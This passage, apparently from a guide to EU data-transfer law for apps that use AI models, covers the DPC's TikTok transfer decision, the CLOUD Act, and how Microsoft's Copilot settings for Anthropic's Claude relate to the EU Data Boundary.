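An app can use a model made outside the EU without sending messages there. DeepSeek, for example, lets anyone download many of its models, and an app that runs one on its own servers in Europe sends nothing to China. Chapter V is therefore not an obstacle, though the app's operator should still check how DeepSeek trained the model.

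Conversely, data stored on a server in Europe can still count as transferred outside the EU if people elsewhere can see it. The DPC's TikTok decision of May 2025 is the clearest example. TikTok told the inquiry that it stored European users' data outside China, but staff in China could access it remotely. The DPC treated that access as a transfer to China and fined TikTok €530 million: €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for failing to explain them properly to users. It gave TikTok six months to comply or suspend the transfers. No other EU authority objected to the draft decision, but TikTok appealed.

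Because TikTok relied on the standard clauses, it had to verify and demonstrate that the data its staff accessed had essentially equivalent protection. The DPC therefore didn't have to find that Chinese officials had accessed anyone's data. In its own assessment, TikTok acknowledged that several Chinese laws, including those on counter-espionage and national intelligence, differ materially from EU standards. The DPC found that TikTok hadn't assessed Chinese law adequately, so TikTok couldn't know which extra protections it needed. In April 2025 TikTok admitted that some European data had in fact been on servers in China, and the DPC opened a second inquiry that July.

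The same reasoning applies to an AI provider that runs its model in Frankfurt but lets engineers at a sister company in Beijing open failed prompts, or sends flagged messages to moderators in the Philippines. The app's operator should therefore check who can see the text and from where, as well as where the servers are. An employee who opens a file on a business trip isn't a separate company, so the EDPB doesn't count that as a transfer, although the employer must still keep the data secure. On Telegram's Cocoon network, even the machine that summarises a message could belong to someone in almost any country.

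A provider's home government may also be able to obtain data stored on its European servers. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can order American companies to produce data they control, wherever they store it. In June 2025, a legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee that data in France would never go to US authorities without French approval. He said this had not happened.

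### Claude in Microsoft's Copilot

Suppose Ben writes to Anna at work. Her employer uses Microsoft's assistant Copilot, which can search and summarise her emails and Teams chats. Since September 2025, Microsoft has been adding Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, to Copilot alongside OpenAI's models. The terms have changed several times.

At first, an employer that turned on Claude in Microsoft's products used it under Anthropic's own terms. Microsoft said that its data-processing addendum and its promises about where data is stored did not apply, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025). In January 2026 Anthropic became a Microsoft sub-processor, which brought Claude under Microsoft's addendum. Microsoft left Claude off by default in the EU, the UK and the countries of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), but turned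 it on for most business customers elsewhere. It made this exception because Claude was outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's contractual commitment to store and process customers' data within the EU and EFTA.

As an exception to the default, a separate setting for Excel and PowerPoint, with Word to follow, was on for European customers that joined after 25 March 2026, even though Microsoft stated that Claude processed this data outside the boundary. A new customer that had read only about the main setting could easily have missed this one.

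In *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, Lamanna (2026) announced for Microsoft on 5 November that Claude in Copilot would move inside Microsoft's EU Data Boundary by the end of the year. He wrote that Microsoft doesn't use customers' data to train foundation models, and that Claude was off by default in the EU and EFTA. On 9 December 2026, Microsoft will turn Claude on for every user at EU and EFTA organisations that haven't chosen a setting, according to Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026). erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026) adds that organisations using the "Microsoft 365 apps only" option will also move to "All users" unless they choose otherwise. Administrators can switch Claude off before or after that date.

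Moving Claude inside the boundary removes much of the transfer problem, but also makes it easier for an employer to add a second AI company without deciding to. The employer is normally the controller for Anna's work email, so it has to know that Anthropic's model may now process what Ben writes. If its administrator overlooks the notice and leaves the setting unchanged, Ben's emails may reach that model.

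The boundary also doesn't cover every version of Claude. Some advanced models, such as Claude Fable 5, can be used only if Anthropic keeps data. According to Microsoft's documentation, as quoted by Topedia Blog, Microsoft's customer agreement doesn't apply to this data. These models remain off by default, and an employer that turns them on needs to check the transfer rules again.

In July 2026, InfoQ (2026) reported that Microsoft Foundry, a separate service for developers who build their own products, offered no European data zone for Claude. Even when Microsoft hosted the model, automatic safeguards could flag content for review by Anthropic's safety team, so some data could leave Microsoft's cloud. A messaging app that builds on Foundry therefore can't rely on what Microsoft promises Copilot customers and has to check Foundry's own terms.
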